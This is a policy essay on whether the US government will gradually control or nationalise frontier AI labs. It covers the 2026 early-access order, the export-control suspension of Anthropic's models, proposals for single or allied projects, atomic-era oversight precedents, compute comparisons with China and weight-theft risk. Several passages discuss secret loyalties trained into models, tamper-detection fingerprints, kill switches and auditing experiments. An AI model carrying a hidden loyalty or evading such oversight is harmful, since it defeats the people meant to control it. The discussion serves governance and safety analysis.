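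The order sets up a process built around the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come long before the public gets the model. The order does not specify whether "access" includes a copy of the weights.

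An earlier draft, from May, was more demanding. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that it allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

The order formally leaves decisions with the labs. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. But officials gained some influence over when a model comes out and who gets it first. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the order creates a lot of permanent machinery for a voluntary scheme. AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access whether or not a rule requires it. Refusing probably looked risky, because the Pentagon had blacklisted a lab for saying no three months earlier.

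The president cited only his general authority for the order, not a particular law. The lack of a specific law matters less because companies join the arrangement by choice, and so have little to sue over. Outsiders would also find it hard to contest. The NSA's tests are classified, so a rival or an independent scientist can't check whether a rating was fair, and the order creates no rights that a court could enforce.

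### Eighteen days, by letter

Ten days later the government did stop a release. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Fable 5, which it had just released, and Mythos 5, the restricted model behind it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

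Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could already do whatever this workaround unlocked. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard across the industry, new releases would essentially stop.

The letter relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the law as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and Just Security notes that the department has done this fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. It had apparently never used this power to control who could use an AI model, and Bloomberg Law's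 *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the move unprecedented.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the letter's licence requirement was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority plausible but the facts unclear. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review was more doubtful. Under the rules, a company that releases technology to a foreigner has "exported" it, even without sending it anywhere. But the letter required a licence for the model, and people who use Fable receive only its answers. Merely making it possible for a foreigner to get an answer may not count as a release either.

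The dispute ended before any court decided the question. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

Anthropic made three promises in return, or at least at the same time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes its promises to let federal authorities test frontier models before release, to assign its own research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of safeguard failures. The order of 2 June had made early access voluntary, and Anthropic had agreed to provide it by the end of the month.

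This is the clearest case of a decision moving from a company to the state. For 18 days the Commerce Department decided who could use Anthropic's best models. The executive order's language on licensing did not prevent this, because the order also left every agency's existing powers unchanged.

Very few people had to agree to the decision. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A company can challenge such a letter in court, but a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic's customers had lost the product that evening. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long fight with a government that could switch off its main product would have worried investors. Anthropic complied within hours, while arguing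 that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases only through a clear and transparent process set out in law.

### How well the forecast fits

The table compares some of the levers from *Soft Nationalization* with what the government had publicly done by December 2026.

| Lever in the 2024 list | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on powerful models | Ordered in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
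| Early government access to models | Voluntary since June 2026 |
| Ban on foreign users | Applied to two Anthropic models for 18 days |
| Minority government stake | Trump has raised the idea; no deal |
| Government seats on labs' boards | None |
| Government approval of large training runs | None |
| Central allocation of compute | None |
| Full buyout | None |

Cheng and Katzke predicted the government's choice of tools well. Two years before the Fable letter, they suggested that Washington might bar categories of foreigners from using frontier models. They were also right that officials would use such measures before trying to buy anything.

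Their forecast looks weaker on the direction of change. They expected the government to take more control step by step as its worries grew, but it has given up control about as often as it has taken it. Trump revoked the reporting rule, Lutnick withdrew his own licence requirement, and a judge blocked the government-wide ban. Some influence usually remained, such as through Anthropic's promises about early access, but those promises are much weaker than a licence.

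The Cairo Review's stages also did not arrive in order, so they work better as a list of kinds of control than as a timetable. Claude was running on classified networks by February 2026. By June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. This was operational integration, yet no federal rule then required the labs to tell the government what they were training.

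The essay's trigger about dangerous capabilities has arguably occurred, since Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public is almost exactly what the essay describes. The US government responded with a voluntary order and a short suspension. This supports the view that officials try less drastic measures first, but it doesn't show what they would do about something much more dangerous.

The theory is also hard to test more generally, because any new government power counts as another step and any retreat can count as a pause before the next one. The evidence against it would be clearer if models became much more capable over several years while the government permanently gave up its influence, or if the state suddenly seized a lab without trying anything milder first.

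### When stopping a lab is not enough

Some of the reasons for expecting a gradual path depend on officials continuing to treat AI as an ordinary industry. Compensation, lawsuits and falling share prices look like serious obstacles now, but if the president and Congress became convinced that a lab was about to build superintelligence, they would probably overcome them, and might do so quickly.

Cheng and Katzke can reply by asking what ownership would give the state that it couldn't get otherwise. Most of what the US government wants concerns national security. It can block foreigners' access to a model by letter and obtain a military version by contract. It has no obvious need to own the civilian side of the business, such as tools that help people write emails.

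This reply works better for stopping models than for getting them built. A licence requirement can keep a model off the market, but it can't make unwilling researchers train a different one. To get a model built, the government needs a willing supplier, and so far it has had several. Hegseth could drop Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and others also make capable models.

If only one lab had had a system the military considered vital, and that lab had refused to supply it, Hegseth could not have turned to a competitor, and cutting the lab off would have hurt the Pentagon more than the company. Forcing the lab to cooperate, or taking it over, would then have looked much more attractive. The gradual path therefore depends partly on there being several good labs.

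Control without ownership isn't necessarily the safer path for people who worry about concentrated power. Congress would have to debate something like the Sanders bill and pass it in a public vote, while the letter that switched off Fable needed only a commerce secretary's signature. A government that controls the labs through a string of such letters could gain a lot of influence that no legislature approved, though each letter would be easier to withdraw than a nationalisation would be to undo.

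### Whether it ends in one project

Some people accept that control will come gradually but still think it must end with a single project. In their Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson answer three arguments for this view.

One claim is that training will become too expensive for more than one organisation. That depends on revenue as well as cost, as with the two labs that could share a $300 billion market. In a smaller market the margin is thinner. If training costs each lab 100 units and customers spend 250 in total, two labs that split the sales equally take in 125 each and keep 25. A third lab would cut each lab's revenue to about 83 and all three would lose money, so this market can support only two.

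A single project would be cheaper than two labs because it would avoid paying for the same training twice. Forethought accepts this but points out that markets don't always produce the cheapest arrangement, and that competition may generate enough new ideas to make up for the duplicated spending.

The example is fragile because it assumes that the labs split the market evenly and that competition doesn't push prices down. A lab needs 40 per cent of sales to break even. If the leader has 70 per cent, the other lab takes in 75 and loses 25. If a price war shrinks total spending from 250 to 180, two equal labs take in 90 each and both lose money. Schneier and his co-author think that low prices are already a problem for the real labs. Rising costs may therefore still leave only one lab, though the example shows that they don't have to.

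The government could affect the result without owning either lab. In the price war, a defence contract worth an extra profit of 10 to each lab would keep both in business.

A more worrying argument is that once AI does most of the research needed to build better AI, the leading lab's systems would improve themselves faster than its rivals' would, and a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. Forethought's researchers take this seriously and suggest outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its models. They would also require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If its best model had needed 10^28 operations to train, for instance, rivals could buy one that had needed 10^27 and build on it.

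They think that measures like these could make a runaway lead very unlikely if the government carried them out well, though the leading project would still be extremely powerful. Selling weights makes theft easier, because every buyer is another place from which a spy could steal them. Cheap access also conflicts with keeping models like Mythos away from the public. Someone would also have to force the leader to comply, so preventing a single project this way would require a government with much more control over the labs than Washington has now.

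The last argument is that the government will want to be deeply involved for national security reasons and will therefore merge the labs. Forethought agrees about the involvement but not the merger, since the Pentagon already works closely with many competing contractors. The events of 2026 mostly support this view. The government blacklisted one lab, arranged to test models early and suspended two of them, but the number of frontier labs did not change.

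Soft control could still produce a single project if it extended to the right decision. Hastings-Woodhouse described how the government could create one without buying a lab, by telling the cloud companies whose models to train first. So far the government has pressed the labs on releases and permitted uses, but it has not given the cloud companies such orders or taken charge of the weights.

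## Whether a government project would hold more unchecked power than private labs

The Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market with a letter, but nobody could overrule a president's own AI project so easily. But voters can remove a president, while they have no say over who runs Anthropic. Supporters and critics of a government project disagree mainly about which of these checks on power matters more.

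Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI gets so far ahead that it could in effect govern the world. A private company is the least likely developer to get that far, because its government has an army, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government's own project faces no such check at home, although other countries could threaten war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment.

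If a company did get that far, its internal rules would be a weak defence. Nobody has designed or tested boards and shareholder votes for controlling political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders or ignore both. Democracies at least have a record of controlling political power. Forethought's note therefore leans towards a government-led project, preferably one that several governments share, but only for people who take the possibility of a runaway lead seriously.

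Much depends on how far ahead the leading developer gets. While the best lab is only months ahead of its rivals, the state can control it, and private ownership adds a check on the state. If one developer gained an overwhelming lead, the state might lose that control, and the developer's own governance would matter much more. But an overwhelming lead would also help a president ignore Congress and the courts, so the record of democracies may be a poor guide to that case.

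### Four arrangements

Private labs can work under light rules or strong ones, so the choice is wider than private labs or a state project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes what strong rules might involve. (The title refers to the UN's nuclear inspectors and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.) Labs would submit a risk assessment before any very large training run, and a regulator could refuse permission. Auditors would send coded challenges to random chips in data centres, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could block its release. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to collect enough chips to train a frontier model.

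The table gives a rough comparison for the United States. Light rules are close to the position in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who sees what is built | Who can veto a use | Who else has comparable AI | How leaders lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several private labs, light rules | Staff and directors; officials and auditors mostly by agreement | The lab; the government through emergency orders | Rival labs | The board dismisses them, if the founders or largest owners allow it |
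| Several private labs, strong rules | The same people, plus inspectors with a legal right to look | The lab and the regulator, separately | Rival labs | As above; a regulator could also make their removal a condition of a licence |
| One government project | The president, project leaders and cleared members of Congress | The president; Congress through the budget; courts if a case reaches them | Foreign developers, if any have kept up | The president dismisses them; voters or an impeachment remove the president |
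| One project shared by allies | Officials from several countries | The leading country; its allies too, if the treaty says so | Developers outside the alliance | Each country replaces its own officials |

A president might want to use a frontier model to search the tax records of his opponents' donors. Under light rules, one lab can refuse, but he can go to another, as Hegseth did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Strong rules would help if they banned this use for every lab and the regulator did not answer to him. With a single government project, he would not need to persuade any company, though he would have to stop the staff or a congressional committee from exposing him. Foreign officials in a shared project might object, but they could stop him only if the treaty gave them a say in how the US government treats its own citizens, and it is hard to imagine a president signing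 such a treaty.

Having several private labs doesn't guarantee that anyone will refuse a government order, but it makes it more likely that someone outside the government has a model good enough to detect what the government is doing. Strong rules for private labs seem best in theory, because they keep competing labs and add a second veto. But a regulator that can withhold chips could also punish a lab for refusing a president, so much depends on the regulator's independence.

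### Safeguards for a single project

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups has the most detailed list of safeguards for a central project. It recommends oversight by legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied governments. Members of every major party would receive reports on what the most capable systems can do, including systems that only the project's staff use, and on who is using the computing power and for what. Because politicians can't check such reports by themselves, independent auditors would do it for them, with access to the model's internals, training data and preferably code.

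The project would also need checks on its own leaders. Different teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review all the code. Staff would compute a short fingerprint from the finished weights and store it in several places. Changing any of the weights would change the fingerprint, so a later comparison would reveal tampering, but not a secret loyalty that the developers had trained into the model beforehand.

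A rule against partisan use would forbid officials to use the project's AI for the political gain of a person or party. The developers would write the rule into the model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to refuse improper requests. Improper requests would be hard to identify, because explaining the president's tax plan to the public is ordinary government work for most of the year but close to campaigning just before an election. Forethought wants people to review logs of the system's use, since a pattern of misuse may show up only over many sessions. In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson also suggest limiting the project's legal rights so that it could not pay for advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby.

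The Forethought coup paper recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, whose systems could check one another. This fails if every supplier builds its systems with the same project's AI, because that project could corrupt them all. The safeguard therefore needs at least two independent frontier developers, which is an argument against a strict single project, since that would leave only one.

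Other military safeguards would still work with one developer. Each officer could command only a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would need human subordinates to cooperate before using many at once. Alternatively, a large group could act only after several people approved the order, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Engineers could add an off-switch that works regardless of what the model does. Forethought also raises the possibility of banning autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, which would leave the response to any domestic uprising to human soldiers.

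Another approach is to limit the project to training models and testing their safety, while private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or decide alone how people used the technology, and the United States would still have only one team racing to train larger models. But the project would still be the first to hold each new model, and any hidden flaw in a model would pass to every company that built on it. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the project did not secretly use its best model for anything besides training and safety testing.

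Cheap access to near-frontier models would give newspapers, courts and opposition parties tools almost as good as the government's. The project could still cut them off if they used the models through a website or program. Selling them the weights would protect them better, because they would keep their own copies. Under Hadshar and Davidson's rule for a runaway leader, rivals could buy models trained with a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

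How far behind the buyers would be depends on the pace of progress. Belfield notes that GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, so at that pace a tenfold gap would put the buyers about a year behind, or less if algorithms also improved. If AI sped up AI research, the same gap might amount to only a few months, though a few months could then matter much more.

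The buyers would also need permission to train. If the government had banned private frontier training, they could use the weights they bought but could not build on them to catch up. Allowing them to train would turn the single project into a leader with licensed competitors. That may be a better arrangement, but it gives up some of the security and central control that were the reasons for merging the labs.

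### What Congress learned about the bomb

Congress has tried before to oversee a secret and dangerous technology that the state ran itself. In 1946 it rejected a War Department bill that would have kept the military closely involved in atomic energy, and instead created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five members. It also created an 18-member Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, drawn from both houses, to oversee the commission.

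The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could be a model for overseeing intelligence, describes the committee as one of the most powerful in congressional history. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to supply any information on atomic energy that the committee requested. The committee also came to authorise the commission's spending, and its senators held hearings on nominees to run the commission.

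From 1951 the committee had a form of veto. Before the agency could exchange restricted nuclear data with another country, it had to submit the plan to the committee and wait 30 days. Congress later extended similar waiting periods to other decisions, including some about secrecy and long-term contracts. The committee rarely had to block anything because officials usually consulted it first.

These powers gave members information that other legislators could not get. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. The military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept them overseas. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

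The committee's concern also led to stronger controls on American nuclear weapons in Europe. Members inspected the weapons in 1960 and found the existing controls inadequate. According to a press report of November 1965, *N.A.T.O. ALLIES HAVE NUCLEAR WARHEADS*, the American commander in Paris was relying on commercial telephone systems to control warheads assigned to units in Italy and elsewhere. The committee's findings were still top secret when the report appeared, so for about five years the public had been unable to judge either the danger or the remedy.

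Officials often told the committee late, or only when it asked. Ramey, the head of the committee's staff, complains in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* (about 1960) that the Defense Department reported only "significant" matters, and only after it had made its decision. The committee got no official word of the "two-key" system, in which the United States and an ally jointly controlled American warheads on the ally's missiles, until members asked for the details. Officials had earlier assured Congress that American forces would keep custody of the warheads.

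Secrecy rules also stopped members from passing on what they knew. A Defense Department report found that radioactive fallout was coming down from the stratosphere much faster than the Atomic Energy Commission had predicted. The department classified the report as confidential. The committee's staff argued until the department gave way, and Senator Clinton Anderson published the findings in March 1959. Ramey thought officials were using both secrecy and leaks to steer public debate, because newspapers kept getting classified details that suited the administration.

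The committee sometimes learned of decisions without having a say in them. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* records officials telling senior members on 1 May 1962 that the president had already decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied NATO forces. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, withheld information from the committee, arguing that he also gave the president confidential advice. He declined another term in 1958 after strong opposition from the committee.

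The committee was also badly placed to stop the nuclear programme, because it helped to run it and its members wanted nuclear power and nuclear weapons to succeed. More information would not have changed that. According to the Congressional Research Service, observers credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, and Symington was shocked by how close it was to the agency and the Pentagon. One member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that it was unclear which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the agency.

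The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a government AI project would face some oversight. Congress had a stronger right to information about the bomb than it has about any AI lab today. But a new oversight committee would lack one of the best tools its atomic-era predecessor had, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not veto executive decisions without passing a law. It would have to rely more on control of funding and the confirmation of appointees.

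An AI committee might also find it harder to get good advice, because a single AI project might leave few outside experts to consult. The old committee could consult outside scientists, and its panel on undersea warfare included Harvard's dean of engineering and a Princeton economist. Copies of a model are also harder to count than warheads.

### Sharing the project with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and got different levels of access depending partly on how much they paid. That programme is also notorious for delays and overspending. The AI partnership would start with a pilot project, expand if it went well and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. He ranks it against the alternatives on seven criteria, with 1 as the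 best.

| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: tests thoroughly before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: avoids provoking conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its own leaders | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

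The ranks add up to 10 points for the allied project and 16 for each of the other two. These totals shouldn't carry much weight, because they make feasibility count equally with the other six criteria, and the ranks are Belfield's own judgements. On misuse, the most relevant criterion here, he ranks a purely national project below private companies because it would concentrate a lot of power that its leaders could use to undermine democracy. He thinks allies would make this harder, since a leader would need to explain plans to them and could not easily prepare a surprise in secret.

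The allies' power would still be limited. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and to inform or consult the others, who could complain or leave. The computers would be in the United States, under American guards. An ally that left might lose its access while the project carried on. Allies that make chips or chipmaking machines could withhold them, but this threat would weaken once the project owned enough chips.

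The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The government put much of the project's money in an account that it hid from both Congress and the cabinet. Britain and Canada contributed research and some of their scientists, but the United States excluded both countries from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a more encouraging precedent. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone but wanted allies and developing countries to join, partly to win influence over the Soviet Union. It began serious planning with other countries in 1962, and the founding members signed an interim agreement in 1964.

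The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, so if those three sided with Washington, European countries could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and began to move management away from the American company that had run the system.

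With satellites, a leading country gave up control of an important technology by agreement. But everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made the promise to renegotiate easier to make and keep, whereas a lead in AI might grow. Satellites also had fewer military uses than AI, and armed forces built separate classified systems for their most sensitive messages. The same frontier model can do both commercial and military work, which would make its owner less willing to share it.

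Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat rules to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Decisions about the model's goals, the release of its weights and its deployment would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. To reach two-thirds, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points, about as much as the other eight founders would hold together.

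This design supplements voting with physical and technical controls. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and give a part to each founder, so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. A president could not cancel these arrangements by signing an order. But somebody has to decrypt a model to run it, and a host country might then copy it. Shutting down the data centres would not delete a copy held elsewhere.

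The note tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options. Its main concerns about such a project are bureaucracy, bad decisions and the risk that it would concentrate more power than well-regulated private labs would. Strong regulation of several labs is therefore the most serious alternative, even for someone who favours an international project.

A third design leaves out both the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes that middle powers pool their computers, researchers and data. Member states would oversee appointed leaders who could make quick decisions. The plan would create another democratic source of advanced AI, though it would not give anyone a say in Washington's decisions. Foreign experts could test American claims,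 and countries that disliked American terms could go elsewhere.

Middle powers probably could not keep up. By the blueprint's estimate, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Five planned European "gigafactories" would have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, or 500,000 in total. If each chip matched an H100, the 500,000 would be less than a third of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Newer chips would narrow the gap, and Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Europe plans seven gigafactories.

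Abecassis and colleagues answer that clever methods can partly make up for fewer chips, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral have shown. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of those researchers may be happy where they are. The partnership would also depend on American chips, and a president who disliked having a competitor could block their sale.

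### Checks that a government can take back

Hadshar and Davidson's objection, that a government project could change its policy and carry on, applies to most of these safeguards. They give several replies to it in the coup paper they wrote with Finnveden.

Some checks can't be removed without another party's consent. A government that buys AI from a company can't rewrite the terms of service by itself, and officials can fight changes that would take away their information or authority. Many leaders may be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling safeguards first. Removing safeguards is also harder to justify when they barely slow the work. Leaders who don't know who will be able to seize power have a reason to support limits on everyone.

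In 2026 the Pentagon could not make Anthropic change its terms, so it blacklisted the company and used other suppliers, which shows a problem with the reply about contracts. Competition between labs makes a hidden loyalty easier to catch, but it also helps the government replace a lab that refuses its demands. Strong rules that bound every lab could prevent such replacements. Under a single government project, any refusal would have to come from inside the government.

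Competition could also end, whether because a president merged the labs, costs rose, or one lab gained a runaway lead. The useful comparison is how hard each check is to remove. Biden imposed his reporting rule for AI labs by executive order, and his successor revoked it with one signature. The duty to inform the atomic energy committee was set by statute, and it survived hostile officials for three decades until Congress itself disbanded the committee in 1977. Encrypted weights held in nine countries might be even harder to get around.

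Even a good statute may not restrain a leader who already has an obedient AI workforce and a large lead. Safeguards are most useful earlier, when they can still prevent anyone from gaining that position. This is a reason to put them into law before any merger, rather than rush the project and promise to add them later.

### Evidence that would help to settle it

Researchers could test one of the critics' central claims now. One team would train a secret loyalty into a model, and outside teams with weaker models would try to find it. If the outsiders usually succeeded, even with much less computing power, Congress could hire auditors to check a single project. If only teams with equally capable models succeeded, the case for keeping several labs would be much stronger.

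A small pilot project, such as Belfield's, could test whether the government keeps its promises about access. It would need to last long enough for a real temptation to arise, such as a model with valuable hacking skills that the intelligence agencies wanted for themselves. Even then, good behaviour in a small project would be only weak evidence of how the government would behave in one with far more power.

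Forethought's two researchers say they might change their minds if someone designed a convincing way for a single project to share access and prevent coups. Their case against a merger also relies on effective regulation of private labs, which needs to be tested separately. If a regulator blocked a profitable release and also defended a lab that had refused an unlawful government request, that would be good evidence for keeping the labs private under strong rules.

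The answer may depend most on how far ahead the leading lab is, which outsiders can track. If several labs stay within a few months of each other, they can check one another and the government can control them all. If one lab starts to pull permanently ahead, keeping it private will no longer preserve much competition, and the choice will be whether one company or one government controls the most advanced AI.

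## Whether a single project would help in the race with China

Aschenbrenner wanted a government-led project largely to keep the United States ahead of China. He expected it to move faster than separate labs and guard its secrets better. A longer lead could give the project time to make its models safe. Speed is the easiest of these benefits to estimate, because there are reasonable figures for how many chips each side has.

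### What pooling the chips would buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that a merger would give the largest American project four to five times as much compute. That alone would bring the next big jump in scale forward by about a year. If the government also spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme at its peak, they thought the gain would be closer to two years.

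More recent figures support the estimate for the merger, but the money would now add less. The five leading labs together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace it would have reached the combined total in about 11 months. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, roughly four times the Apollo figure.

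A project could gain perhaps another six months by cutting off the labs' customers and using the chips that serve them for research too, if the other labs split their compute between research and customers as evenly as OpenAI does. But around a billion OpenAI users would lose access, and the labs would lose their income.

The gain from pooling would also come only once. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A merged project would have to keep growing at a similar pace, without competitors to push it, or it would lose its head start.

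Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, but nobody has a good estimate of how much this would slow the work. A delay of 11 months would cancel the gain from the chips. Some delay seems unavoidable, since researchers would need security clearances and the labs use different kinds of chips. Anthropic rents chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and software written for one kind often needs a lot of work before it runs well on another. Berg and Ho add that a very large training run needs a series of smaller trial runs first, and extra chips can't fully speed these up.

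On the other hand, each lab presumably knows training methods that its rivals don't, and sharing them might save months. So the 11-month figure is a fairly solid estimate of the time gained from the chips, but whether the project as a whole would be faster is a matter of judgement.

### The gap that already exists

Even without a merger, American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

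Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. The table compares this total with some American figures and with a large data centre belonging to the Chinese company Huawei, described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

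| Computing power | Millions of H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Five leading American labs, end of 2025 | 6.1 |
| All of China, end of 2025 | About 2 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre, Tennessee, November 2026 | About 1.2 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, Inner Mongolia, November 2026 | 0.08 |

OpenAI alone was using almost as much compute as all of China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. A large advantage in chips has not produced an equally large lead, which is a reason to doubt that another 3.5-fold increase would open a decisive gap.

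Decisions about chip exports could matter as much as a merger of the labs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the sale would more than double China's stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory chips. A government could therefore do a lot to stay ahead by controlling exports and catching smugglers, without a merger.

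### A longer lead and the chance to pause

Forethought points out that speeding up could make it easier to slow down later. If an American lab built AI that matched human experts while China was six months behind, the lab could pause for up to six months to check that the system was safe and still be level with China when it restarted. If a merger had added 11 months to the lead, the project could pause for up to 17 months.

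A pause would probably be most useful just after AI reaches human level. Researchers would then have a very capable system to study, but it would not yet be far beyond their understanding.

The extra 11 months would disappear if China merged its own labs and sped up by the same amount. Both countries would then reach superintelligence sooner, leaving less time for safety research, and the American lead would be no longer than before. Forethought thinks China might be faster and more efficient at centralising. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A blockade would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

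A long lead also helps only if the project's leaders are willing to use it. If they had justified the project's expense and secrecy by the need to beat China, an engineer who asked for a six-month halt would be asking them to give up the lead they had promised. They also might not know how long they could safely pause, because China would have good reason to hide its progress.

The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

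Forethought's best guess is that merging American AI projects into one would intensify the race with China and would not make an American victory much more likely. That guess depends heavily on how China would react, and there is no direct evidence about that. It is much more certain that a longer lead would allow a longer pause, because the leader can pause until its rival catches up.

### Guarding one set of weights or five

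Merging the labs into one project would reduce the number of security systems that could fail, and probably the number of advanced models to protect. The project would also have a larger security budget than any single lab, and help from the government's best specialists.

The number of targets affects the risk of theft. Suppose five labs have equally good models and a foreign spy agency has a 10 per cent chance of stealing each lab's weights in a given year. If the attempts are independent, the agency has a 41 per cent chance of stealing at least one set. A single project with the same 10 per cent risk would be much safer.

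But spies would try harder to steal from the single project, because it would have the best model and there would be no second-best American lab to steal from instead. They might also start earlier, before the project's security was ready. In the example, the merger would still improve security unless the extra effort raised the risk of theft from 10 per cent to more than 41 per cent. The figures are invented, so they are not evidence of how likely that is.

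The project's security would also depend on its size. A spy could try to bribe any employee or enter any building, so merging five organisations wouldn't by itself reduce these risks. If the project grew larger than the labs it replaced, it could have more weak points than they did.

Forethought concludes that a single project is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China. A terrorist group that could break into a careless private lab might have no chance against a well-guarded government site. But China has some of the world's most capable spies and would have the strongest reason to keep trying.

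The government could instead help several labs protect themselves, or set strict standards and leave the companies to meet them. If the help halved each lab's risk in the example to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 41 per cent to 23 per cent. That is still higher than the single project's 10 per cent, but the companies would stay separate and keep competing.

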